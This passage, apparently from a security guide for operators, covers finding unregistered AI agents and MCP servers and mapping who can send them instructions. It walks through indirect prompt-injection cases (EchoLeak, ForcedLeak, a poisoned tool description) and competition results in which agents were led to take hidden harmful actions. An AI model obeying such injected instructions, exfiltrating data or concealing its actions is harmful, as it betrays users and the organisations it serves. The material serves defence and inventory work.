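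In the same survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident of their visibility into agents. Since 82% had found an unknown agent, at least half must have found one and still been highly confident. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this misplaced confidence, and in many cases it probably is. But a company that searches well will find unknown agents, and it has some reason to be confident. Some of the 18% who found none may not have looked.

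Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's analysts handled the data. Results vary widely among sponsored surveys on this subject. In this one, 65% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year, compared with 47% in another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the security vendor Zenity paid for. In a third survey, the Alliance noted that answers about numbers of agents showed confusion over what an autonomous agent is.

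These surveys show that many organisations have found agents they did not know about, but they can't be used to estimate how many a particular company has. The most useful result may be where respondents found the agents: 51% named internal automation or scripting environments, 47% named platforms for building on language models, 40% named software services with built-in automation, and 40% named developers' own workflows.

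Measurements from machines, even a vendor's, are better evidence than opinions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites the security firm Snyk, which found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of the nearly 10,000 developer environments it examined. Developers use these tools more than most people, so the share among ward staff would be much lower.

### Six places to search

| Place | What a search can show | What it misses | Cost in privacy | Typical false alarm |
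| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' machines | Installed and running agents, local tool servers, and whose account they use | Cloud agents, personal devices, short runs between scans | High: findings show when each person works with an agent | Developer tools that behave like agents |
| Network traffic | Connections to known AI services | Local models, laptops elsewhere, the program behind a connection | High if the analysis can reveal what people discuss | Approved software using the same service |
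| Cloud and software-service administration logs | Agents built on that platform | Agents built anywhere else | Moderate: logs name employees | Abandoned experiments |
| Code repositories | Calls to models, tool-server settings, addresses written into code | Scripts nobody uploaded | Low for company code | Examples that nobody runs |
| Billing records | Paid AI services and the department paying | Free tools and local models | Low, though expense claims name people | Chat subscriptions without an agent |
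| Public internet | Tool servers that strangers can reach | Local and internal servers | Low for the operator's own addresses | Servers that belong to someone else |

Administration logs and bills are the easiest place to start because the operator already has them. With the right licences and preview features enabled, Microsoft Defender lists the custom agents in an organisation's Copilot Studio account. It can also find agents built on Microsoft Foundry and on Amazon's and Google's platforms. Lists like these are the main way to find agents that run entirely in the cloud and leave nothing on a laptop. The search should also cover the platform's list of connected apps.

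Activity logs are harder to use than lists of agents, because an agent with a delegated token acts under an employee's name. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), another sponsored survey, 68% of organizations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity.

Bills show which department to contact. But free tools produce no invoices, and Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 70% of those who regularly used AI at work used free public tools, and only 42% used tools from their employer. Bills also don't show which models an agent uses if it gets them through an aggregator, a company that resells many developers' models, because the aggregator appears as one supplier.

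Searching code repositories can uncover tool servers that a search of machines misses. Many agents read a settings file inside the project they are working on, and this file lists the project's tool servers. The search can find these files, along with code that calls a model.

A line of code does not prove that anyone runs it, and automated checks make mistakes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 14,353 MCP servers, flagged nearly one in ten for settings that could expose them to the network without authentication. About three in ten of those flags were wrong (precision 0.71). An operator searching for any mention of a model can expect a higher rate of false alarms.

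Network monitoring usually works by comparing connections with a catalogue of known services. Canale and Soulis give the example of Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, which can discover only the 31,000-plus applications in its catalogue. An approved application and the pharmacist's script look the same on the network if they call the same model provider. An agent that uses a model on its own machine sends nothing for the monitor to record.

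Researchers have tried to learn more from encrypted traffic by studying the size and timing of the data. In work that Canale and Soulis cite, one team could fairly reliably identify which agent had produced a stretch of traffic, and another reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses. An employer who analyses traffic closely enough to recognise an agent might therefore also learn what an employee discussed with it. At a hospital, that could include patients' details.

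### Nine classes of agent and six layers of evidence

In May, Microsoft (2026) announced previews of tools that find agents on employees' machines and in the cloud. Discovery starts automatically on machines that are enrolled in Microsoft Defender and meet its requirements. The product recognises more than 20 named agents and, according to Microsoft, shows which tool servers they use and whether they can act without asking for approval.

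Defender counts each combination of user, device and type of agent once, so a person who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders has one entry. This is sensible for counting users, but each folder can have its own tool servers, so an inventory of instruction paths might need many more records. A list of products also won't include a script that somebody wrote last week.

Canale and Soulis set out to find such scripts as well as products. They sort the evidence an agent can leave on a Windows machine into six layers:

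1. **Identity:** the program's name, location and publisher's signature.
2. **Running structure:** its command line, the processes it starts and the components it loads.
3. **Network:** its connections and the services at the other end.
4. **Installation:** records of installed programs, editor extensions and packages.
5. **Configuration:** settings folders, tool-server definitions and addresses of model services.
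6. **History:** traces that Windows or the agent keeps of past use.

They then divide agents and related software into nine classes and map where each is usually visible.

| Class | Examples | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | All layers except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All layers except running structure |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | All layers except running structure |
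| Agents inside other editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six layers |
| Agentic browsers and extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks and software kits | CrewAI, OpenAI Agents SDK | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Running structure, network |
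| Agent infrastructure | MCP servers, relays | Running structure, configuration |

The classes overlap, since a coding agent may run inside an editor and start several tool servers, but the table shows why software inventories miss home-made agents. On the test laptop, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A short Python agent left only a connection to a model service and the shell it used to run commands, both of which disappear when the script stops.

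### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Security software often catches unknown malware by its behaviour, and agents appear to have a distinctive pattern. They connect to a remote service and run commands between messages. Canale and Soulis argue that a detector cannot rely on this pattern. They describe what a running program *p* leaves on a machine as a pair:

*x(p)* = (*β(p)*, *ι(p)*)

Here *β(p)* is the program's behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and *ι(p)* is its identity, meaning anything that names the software or the service it talks to. Let *a* be an agent and *b* the same program talking to a non-AI service, such as a site that distributes software packages. The two behave identically, so *β(a)* = *β(b)*, and any detector *f* that uses only behaviour must give *f(a)* = *f(b)*. It will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about *b*,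 which Canale and Soulis call the agent's behavioural twin.

The logic is trivial, as they say themselves, and its importance depends on how much ordinary software resembles an agent. A lot of the software on developers' machines does. For example, `npm install` downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts in a shell, and code editors keep connections open and have built-in terminals.

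A better behavioural detector may still be possible, because Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules about processes and connections. Real agents may differ from real automation in finer ways, such as the rhythm in which a model streams its answer.

Their own program, Agent Detector, combines behaviour with identity. It reports a probable agent when a process communicates with a model service and has started a shell or similar program. If the provider reserves a range of network addresses for its models, the program recognises the service by its address. Otherwise, it checks the DNS cache, where Windows briefly keeps the names and addresses of services the machine has looked up. Its catalogue contains 184 entries for model services and related sites, and signatures for 39 tools.

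### What the detector found and missed

Canale and Soulis tested the program on one Windows 11 laptop with three groups of software:

- **Twelve synthetic agents.** Most contacted a real model service with an invalid key, so no model answered, and ran harmless commands.
- **Three AI components that were not agents.** One loaded software for running a model, one was a tool server, and one called a model without having any tools.
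- **Nine ordinary workloads.** Three were behavioural twins, five were common developer tasks, and one had inherited an AI-related setting.

They ran everything five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times as an administrator. The table gives the outcome in most of the ordinary user's runs.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | Ordinary workloads flagged (of 9) |
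| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script runner with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

The product-name detector was bound to fail because none of the synthetic agents was a product. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`, as expected from the argument. Agent Detector found two of its 12 agents in only three of the five runs. When run as administrator, it found 11 and missed one because of the timing of the scans.

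The perfect score makes the program look more reliable than the evidence supports. Canale and Soulis had corrected the program after seeing earlier results. One version wrongly flagged the workload with the inherited setting, and the next missed all four agents whose providers share network addresses with other companies. Those five cases show that the corrections work, but not how the program would do on new cases. The samples are also small. Finding 12 out of 12 is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and raising no false alarms in nine workloads is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about a third.

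The program completely missed three harder cases: an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan, one that reached its model through an unknown relay written into the script, and one inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs in a virtual machine on Windows. Continuous logging of new processes and name lookups could catch the five-second agent, but would collect far more data. A code search could find the script with the relay if it was in the company's repository.

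Scans can also miss agents that run for longer. Canale and Soulis scanned an intermittently active agent 40 times at random intervals and detected it 15 times (about 38%). If hourly scans are independent, an agent like this that works for eight hours would escape all eight scans about 2% of the time (0.625⁸). If it worked for only one hour a day, the scans would miss it on most days.

That agent used a provider with its own address range. If the provider had used shared addresses, the program would have needed to catch the connection and a shell at the same moment, which happened in only four of the 40 scans. At that rate, all eight scans would miss the agent at least 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

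When a service shared its address with others, the program could identify it only while its name was in the DNS cache, which in the tests was never longer than five minutes. An hourly scan would therefore have at most about a one-in-twelve chance of recognising a home-made agent that kept one connection open for an hour, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a machine has no agents.

Each scan took about 0.15 seconds, so the main drawbacks are the loss of privacy and the strain on people's patience. The program does not read prompts or files, but its hourly findings together show when each person works with an agent. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that EU data protection law requires an impact assessment. French law also requires employers to tell staff before collecting information about them this way and, in companies with at least 50 employees, to consult the works council.

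### Tool servers on the public internet

Padilla searched eleven sources for MCP servers: a public log of website certificates, four sites where developers publish code or packages (GitHub, Hugging Face, npm and PyPI), three directories of MCP servers, and three services that scan the internet. In four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla's software sent each candidate address the opening message of an MCP connection. It confirmed 640 different servers and tested 414 of them for security flaws.

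Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, but not all of these were open to everyone, because some used a fixed token or an API key. In the third run, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. The choice of servers raised the 91.8% figure, because Padilla did not test servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, which are likely to be better protected.

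In a larger scan, reported in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified 7,973 live servers. About 41% had no authentication, 30% used OAuth and 29% used fixed tokens or keys. All 119 OAuth servers that the team could test in full had at least one flaw.

Padilla attributes the disappearance of 41.6% of servers within three days of the third run to short-lived deployments, but the scan itself may explain part of the loss. Between the second and third runs, the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, while the list of candidates grew by only 13%. The number confirmed in each run evidently depended on more than how many servers existed, so some of the missing servers may have still existed but failed to respond that day.

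The studies also disagree about how common tool poisoning is, and neither gives operators a reliable rate. In tool poisoning, someone hides malicious instructions in a tool's description. Padilla reports it in 47 of the 414 tested servers, while *Same Name, Different Server* detected none in 14,353. Padilla used a wider definition that includes tools whose descriptions change during a session, and warns that the counts for each type of flaw are estimates.

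These scans also can't show how well companies protect their tool servers. They exclude servers on employees' own machines, which Padilla says may be the majority, and servers inside private networks. Strict enterprise access controls prevented Zhou and colleagues from testing 316 OAuth servers in detail. When they examined a random selection of the servers without authentication, most were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's customer database, intended for internal use, but anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

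The database shows that an internal server can end up on the internet by mistake and that strangers can find it, so an operator should run the same kind of search on its own domain names and network addresses. Recognising a tool server is fairly easy. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 of their results by hand and found only one wrong. Working out who owns a server can be harder. Hosting platforms such as Vercel and Hugging Face give each server an address under the platform's own domain, so a search of the hospital's domains would miss a server that an employee had put on one of these platforms. The hospital may find mentions of the platform in its bills and code.

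### Blocking agents or informing their users

An operator who finds an unregistered agent can block it or tell its user about the rules. Canale and Soulis's program does the latter by opening a window that lists the agents it found and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box to close the window, which reopens after each hourly scan that finds an unapproved agent. A log records who accepted which version of the text, but this doesn't prove that anyone read the text. Any program running under the user's account, including an agent, could write the same log entry.

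Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use unapproved agents mean well, and that blocking the agents drives these people to personal devices, where the employer can't see what they do. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. People who hide their use may also ignore a notice, and Canale and Soulis have not yet tested whether theirs changes what employees do.

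Informing is also slow, since the pharmacist's script could go on reading files and running commands until the pharmacist acted on the notice. Blocking stops the agent at once, but a false alarm can then stop someone's work instead of just taking a minute of their time. If the hospital scanned 1,000 laptops eight times a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would needlessly interrupt about eight people a day.

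Products that block agents are still limited. In May, Microsoft's page for detecting and blocking unapproved agents covered only OpenClaw, on managed Windows machines. Canale and Soulis report that by November the page could detect several agents but still block only one. More general controls can stop any program from running, but the pharmacist's script runs in Python, and blocking Python would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

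Microsoft's scans run without notifying users. Canale and Soulis recommend starting with a silent period so that the operator can measure false alarms and complete its list of approved tools before interrupting anyone. Employers may still be legally required to tell staff about the monitoring beforehand.

How the hospital responds to an unregistered agent or tool server should depend on what it can reach and who can reach it. The hospital could block unregistered agents on machines that open patient records, and immediately disconnect any tool server that lets strangers use its tools. Elsewhere, it could notify the user and allow ten working days to register the agent or remove it. The notice should link to a short registration form so that any agent the user keeps is added to the inventory. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly advises companies not to shut down experimentation, since the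 places where unregistered agents appear also produce useful work. Registration has to be quick, or employees will have a good reason to keep their agents hidden.

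## Documents and messages that a model takes as instructions

Even a complete register of agents omits most of the people who can instruct them. The patients who wrote to the hospital's mailbox had no account on the ward agent, but the agent read their messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example of an attack that uses this kind of access. Someone sends an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward the last month of internal messages. The recipient asks the agent to summarise the inbox, and if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as if the recipient had asked it to. The sender doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

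When an instruction arrives in material the agent reads, security researchers call it indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the person using the agent types the instruction, so the login record shows who it was. After an indirect injection, the operator doesn't know where to start looking for the author unless the inventory lists who can write to the agent's sources. The best current models ignore most of these instructions, but the operator still needs the list, which stays correct even when a supplier switches models.

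### Eight channels

| Channel | Who can write to it | What operators easily overlook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Attachments and calendar invitations |
| Web pages | The site's owner, its advertisers and people who comment | Pages the agent finds by itself during a search |
| Shared files | Everyone with editing rights | Guests from finished projects |
| Support and enquiry forms | Usually the public | Entries can sit in a database for weeks before an agent reads them |
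| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains the tool server | The model reads them even if it never uses the tool |
| Tool results | The maintainer, and anyone whose text the tool returns | Reviews, code comments and status messages |
| Stored memory | The agent, and so anyone whose text it has read before | Notes outlast the message they came from |
| Messages from other agents | Everyone who can instruct the sending agent | Agents at other companies |

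Tool results often contain text from many writers. Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a developer's assistant used a tool to read code on GitHub. A malicious file in a public repository redirected the assistant, which then used a second tool to take data from private repositories. The maintainer of the reading tool had done nothing wrong, and an inventory that listed only the maintainer would have left out everyone who could add a file.

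Fewer people write tool descriptions, but the descriptions get less attention. MCP does not validate them, and according to Shen and colleagues most monitoring systems do not show them. Acharya and Gupta also describe "tool shadowing", in which a server gives its tool the same name as a trusted tool, or a similar description, and receives calls meant for the trusted one. An operator should therefore check each new server's tool names against those already in use.

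Memory makes it harder to clean up after an attack. If an agent reads a malicious email and saves a note based on it, deleting the email does not delete the note, so each note needs a record of its source. Agents also summarise their own earlier work when the context gets too long, and the summary guides what they do next. Willison discusses an OpenAI report on models in training that wrote what Willison calls "self-generated prompt injections" into these summaries. No outsider is involved, but the summary still belongs in the inventory as a source of instructions.

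A message from another organisation's agent can carry instructions from anyone able to influence that agent. Suppose the hospital's ward agent books transport through a firm that replaces its booking form with an agent that answers in free text. The firm's dispatchers, drivers and other customers may all be able to influence those answers. The firm's agent is one more node in the hospital's graph, but the hospital can't see who influences it and has to ask. The case studies in *Agents of Chaos* include agents passing libellous material to other agents, a kind of failure that could spread through a chain like this.

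### EchoLeak: an email and an unlisted way out

In 2025 the security company Aim Security found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and files. The flaw let an outsider extract company data by sending an email. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the email entered Copilot's context as retrieved text, Copilot followed the instructions in it and looked up other company content, and that content was then sent out in a request to an outside address. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world exploit of this kind against a production system, although Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service.

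Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both describe an information leak that an attacker can cause without logging in.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw, which a researcher reported in February 2024, in which an email also got Copilot to collect sensitive information from the inbox. The data left only if the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed this flaw in July 2024, but outsiders' emails could still enter Copilot's context, and in 2025 Aim Security found another way to get data out. A 2024 record that listed "anyone who can email an employee" as the party would still have been correct in 2025.

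A record would have revealed EchoLeak if it had that entry in its party field and listed, in its actions field, every way the assistant could cause a request to an outside address. Operators tend to omit the second part because loading an image or a link preview doesn't look like an action. Their own monitoring may also miss the request. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might have left no trace in the user's browser or company network.

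### ForcedLeak: a public form and a lapsed domain

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. Many of these companies also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which puts a form on a website so that outsiders can leave their details. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* mentions conference attendees as an example. The security company Noma found that the agent could follow instructions written in a form entry when it later processed the entry.

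To get data out, an attacker also needed a domain on Salesforce's trusted list. One of those domains had expired, so an attacker could have taken it over. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the combined flaw a severity of 9.4. Nudge Security dates Noma's report to 28 July 2025 and Salesforce's fix to 8 September.

Two records, one from the customer and one from Salesforce, would together have shown this path, though neither would have looked alarming alone. The customer could have noted that the public writes to its lead records and that an agent reads them. Salesforce could have recorded an owner and an expiry date for each domain on its trusted list.

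Salesforce regained control of the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. This blocks the route by which data could leave, but attackers can still submit instructions through the public form. The safety of customers' data also now depends on another list of trusted addresses, which someone has to keep accurate.

### A tool description with reach over another tool

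Acharya and Gupta summarise the third case, a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. A tool called "Fact of the Day", which had no need to see any messages, had hidden instructions in its description that let it extract a user's entire WhatsApp history.

An ordinary tool register would have listed a tool that returns a fact and a tool that reads WhatsApp, each with suitable permissions. It would not have included the path from the fact tool's maintainer to the agent. A record of that path would give "tool descriptions" as the place of entry and everything the agent can do with all its tools as the actions. Before a tool is approved, somebody has to read the full description that the model receives, which may be longer than the one on the approval screen.

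### How often current models obey

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on an early one, from late 2025. Each of the competition's 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the entrant write part of one source, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. In most scenarios, the entrant had to get the agent to take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply. In one, the entrant had to get the agent to mark an email about an important deadline as read and omit it from a summary.

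The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt, because the entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But successes kept growing in proportion to attempts, so the entrants don't seem to have been running out of ideas.

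Newer models resist attacks collected this way better. Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models in its competitions. In Anthropic's September 2026 results, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. It was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

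Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 show that the result depends heavily on the attacker. The extra safeguards in the table are programs that check what the agent reads for injected instructions. In the browser test, they also block dangerous actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 browser tasks | Attacks developed against an older model, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |
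| 14 tasks on a computer's screen | Program that had practised on the same tasks, 200 attempts each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 40 coding tasks | Program that had practised on the same tasks, 200 attempts each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| The same 40 coding tasks | Stronger version of that program | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Anthropic calls the last test highly permissive, since a real attacker rarely gets to practise on the target. The result is still a reason for caution about the zero in the first row. Even against the same kind of attack, no successful attacks in 110 tasks is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7%.

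In the strongest coding test, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests had diverted about 64% of the requests from Fable 5.1 to that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though the filter may have diverted the most aggressive ones. An operator whose inventory lists only Fable 5.1 would therefore have recorded the wrong model for every successful attack.

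OpenAI measures resistance with its own automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which strangers place in text such as documents, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded much more often than attacks by users against both models. OpenAI also used this type of attacker in training, so Astra might do worse against an unfamiliar one.

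Scores from different editions of a test are hard to compare. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a score of 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark after 15 attempts. In September, Opus 5 scored 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and changed some of the test conditions.

Progress has nevertheless been fast. According to Anthropic's figures for May 2026, reported by VentureBeat, the company's browser agent running Opus 4.8 failed in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 72.8% success rate that Acharya and Gupta cite for poisoned tool descriptions against o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, is now out of date. But companies often keep older models in use. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested old and new models on 40 tasks, found that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average when a model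 judged the results and 15.4% when fixed rules did.

Most of these tests use simulated companies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty for attacks on agents together with the software around them in real products. Its results should be more useful to operators than those of another test of models alone.

### Training the model to rank its sources

One way developers can defend against prompt injection is by training the model to give some sources more authority than others. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to generate malicious instructions, and trains the model to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. Microsoft developed a related technique called spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart so that the model can recognise it more easily.

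Ranking instructions by source barely reduces an agent's usefulness, because the agent can still read everything and use all its tools. It makes the agent unlikely to obey a stranger, but doesn't guarantee that it will refuse in any particular case. If 1,000 malicious emails each had an independent 0.21% chance of success, Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's test, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent. Opus 5 failed on 0.4% of single attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark, which would give a 5.8% chance of at least one failure in 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 4.8%. That difference is too small to be much reassurance to an operator.

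Better training cannot fully solve the problem of false guidelines. The hospital wants its ward agent to follow the guidelines in its reference folder, such as "book a wheelchair for patients after hip surgery". A false guideline in the same folder has the same rank, and only the folder's editing rights distinguish the two. Ranking therefore does not remove any source from the inventory, which must also record which model answered, which safeguards were on, and when someone last tested them together.

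### Designing the system so that text cannot choose actions

The other answer assumes that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text and limits what can happen then. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. For example, an employee at the wholesaler might ask the agent to find Harlow's latest email and change the renewal date to the one it requests:

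1. The first model sees only the employee's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the date, update the contract.
2. The second model reads the email and returns a date. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks a policy, such as a rule that the contract must belong to the customer who sent the email.

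Harlow's email can't add a step that sends the customer list to a stranger, because the model that chose the steps never read it. This guarantee holds for any model and any number of attempts, if the software and the policies are correct. The email can still supply a wrong date, so the guarantee covers the choice of actions and whatever the policies check, but not the accuracy of the data.

Microsoft's related approach, FIDES, uses information flow control to prevent indirect injection deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In information flow control, software labels each piece of data by origin or sensitivity, carries the labels over to anything derived from it, and blocks actions that the labels don't allow.

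These designs work best when the user's request determines the steps. When an employee tells an agent to "deal with whatever came in this morning", the steps depend on the emails, and a strict separation would block the task or require repeated approval. Someone also has to write a policy for each tool and revise it when the work changes.

A simpler approach is to limit which abilities an agent has at the same time. All three leaks required an agent that read untrusted text, had access to private data and could send something out. Meta proposed in 2025 that an agent should have at most two of these abilities in one session unless a human supervises it, and broadened the third to include changing a system. An agent that reads strangers' emails and company files but can't send or change anything can't leak the files. But many companies buy agents to read the mail, look things up and reply,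 which can require all three abilities. The rule also permits some harm, because an agent without access to private data could still post something embarrassing on a stranger's instructions.

Separation changes the inventory more than ranking does. Each source needs a label, trusted or untrusted, and the guarantee fails if the label is wrong. If the wholesaler marked its customer records as trusted because they are internal, the clerks' notes and any form entries in them would pass the checks. Anyone who can edit the labels or policies has as much power as a prompt editor, so the inventory needs a record of them too. In return, the operator can list fewer possible actions for each untrusted source.

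Most operators will need to combine defences. Acharya and Gupta compared 12 defences with their list of 23 kinds of attack on MCP systems, and none covered more than 34% of the list. They estimate that a combination of four layers could cover 91%, but this figure is theoretical and doesn't account for how common each kind of attack is.

### Working through one agent's sources

An operator can review an agent's sources in an afternoon:

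1. List everything the agent reads, using a saved copy of its context. Include tool descriptions, memory and messages from other agents.
2. For each source, use the same backward search as in the hospital example to find everyone who can write to it.
3. Check whether the public can write to it by sending a harmless test sentence from outside, without a login.
4. Write down the worst action that an instruction in that source could cause. Judge this by what the agent's credentials allow, because an agent that obeys a stranger may ignore its standing instructions.
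5. Start with sources that the public can write to and actions that nobody can undo.

For the wholesaler's sales agent, the result might look like this. The last column assumes that the company has introduced a separate reading step.

| Source | Who can write to it | Public? | Worst action now | Worst action after separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales mailbox | Anyone | Yes | Change prices in contracts; email customer data out | Wrong renewal date |
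| Customer notes | 25 clerks, and the website's enquiry form | Yes, through the form | Same | Misleading summary for an employee |
| Parcel messages | The courier and its subcontractor | Unknown | Same | Wrong delivery date in a reply |
| Price-list folder | Four managers and a former consultancy | No | Same | Wrong price in a draft |
| Memory | Anyone who can write to the sources above | Yes, indirectly | Same | None, if it stores only what employees type |

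The fourth column is the same in every row because all the text enters one context. Price changes belong in the table because the agent's login to the contract system allows them, even though its standing instructions forbid them. With this design, the company can rank the sources only by who writes to them.

With the reading step, a model without tools extracts a customer's name and a date from each email, and software passes them on only if the name matches the sender's address in the customer records. The mailbox stays in the inventory because someone who hacks a customer's account could still request a false date. The company can handle that by sending a confirmation to a second contact.

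The company can remove the consultancy's access to the price-list folder the same day, and it can store website enquiries in a separate field that the agent doesn't read. It has to ask the courier who else can write the parcel messages, and it should treat those messages as a public source until it gets an answer.

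## Estimating how many paths an inventory misses

Once the hospital has searched its machines, logs, code and connected apps, its managers will want to know how complete the inventory is. Coverage is the share of existing instruction paths that the inventory lists. The hospital can't calculate it directly because it doesn't know how many paths exist. More searching doesn't solve this. When a search finds nothing new, the hospital can't tell whether no paths are left or the method can't detect those that remain. Confidence is a poor guide too, since many people in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey were highly confident despite having found agents they hadn't known about.

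The hospital can measure how often one search finds the paths that another has found. If two good searches keep finding different paths, there are probably more that both missed. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between the searches to estimate how many.

### Two searches and their overlap

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to 1896, when the biologist Petersen estimated how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a later catch is marked. An operator can compare two lists of paths in the same way. For example, the hospital could compile one list from its access settings and another from the logs of what its agents have read.

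Let *N* be the unknown number of paths. The settings search finds *n₁* of them, the log search finds *n₂*, and *m* paths are on both lists.

1. The chance that the settings search finds a given path is about *n₁*/*N*, and for the log search it is about *n₂*/*N*.
2. If the searches are independent, the chance that both find it is the product of the two.
3. The number on both lists should therefore be about *m* ≈ *N* × (*n₁*/*N*) × (*n₂*/*N*) = *n₁n₂*/*N*.
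4. Rearranging gives *N* ≈ *n₁n₂*/*m*.

Suppose the settings search finds 120 paths, the log search finds 90, and 60 are on both lists. The hospital has found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different paths. The settings search found 60 of the 90 paths in the logs, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of the paths the log search missed, its 120 paths are two-thirds of the total. The total would then be about 180, and about 30 paths would be on neither list.

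The simple formula is unreliable for small numbers and gives no answer at all if the lists have nothing in common. Most users prefer a correction that Chapman published in 1951:

*N* ≈ (*n₁* + 1)(*n₂* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1 = (121 × 91)/61 − 1 ≈ 179.5

The usual estimate of its variance is

(*n₁* + 1)(*n₂* + 1)(*n₁* − *m*)(*n₂* − *m*) / [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)] = (121 × 91 × 60 × 30)/(61² × 62) ≈ 85.9

The standard error is the square root of this, about 9.3. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95% interval of 161 to 198 paths, so between 11 and 48 are missing.

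Webster and Kemp argue that Chapman's formula suits searches that stop after a fixed number of finds. For two searchers who each look for everything, Webster and Kemp estimate the number missed as (*n₁* − *m* + 1)(*n₂* − *m* + 1)/*m*. This gives 31.5 for the hospital, close to Chapman's 29.5. The choice of formula matters much more when the lists barely overlap. In one of their examples, where lists of 323 and 101 people had only three in common, Chapman's formula gives a total of 8,261 and theirs gives 11,014, with a standard deviation of 7,638. An operator with so few matches can conclude little except that its searches are poor. *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* notes that the usual variance formulas often perform badly in small samples, so the interval is also less trustworthy when there are few matches.

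### What makes the estimate wrong

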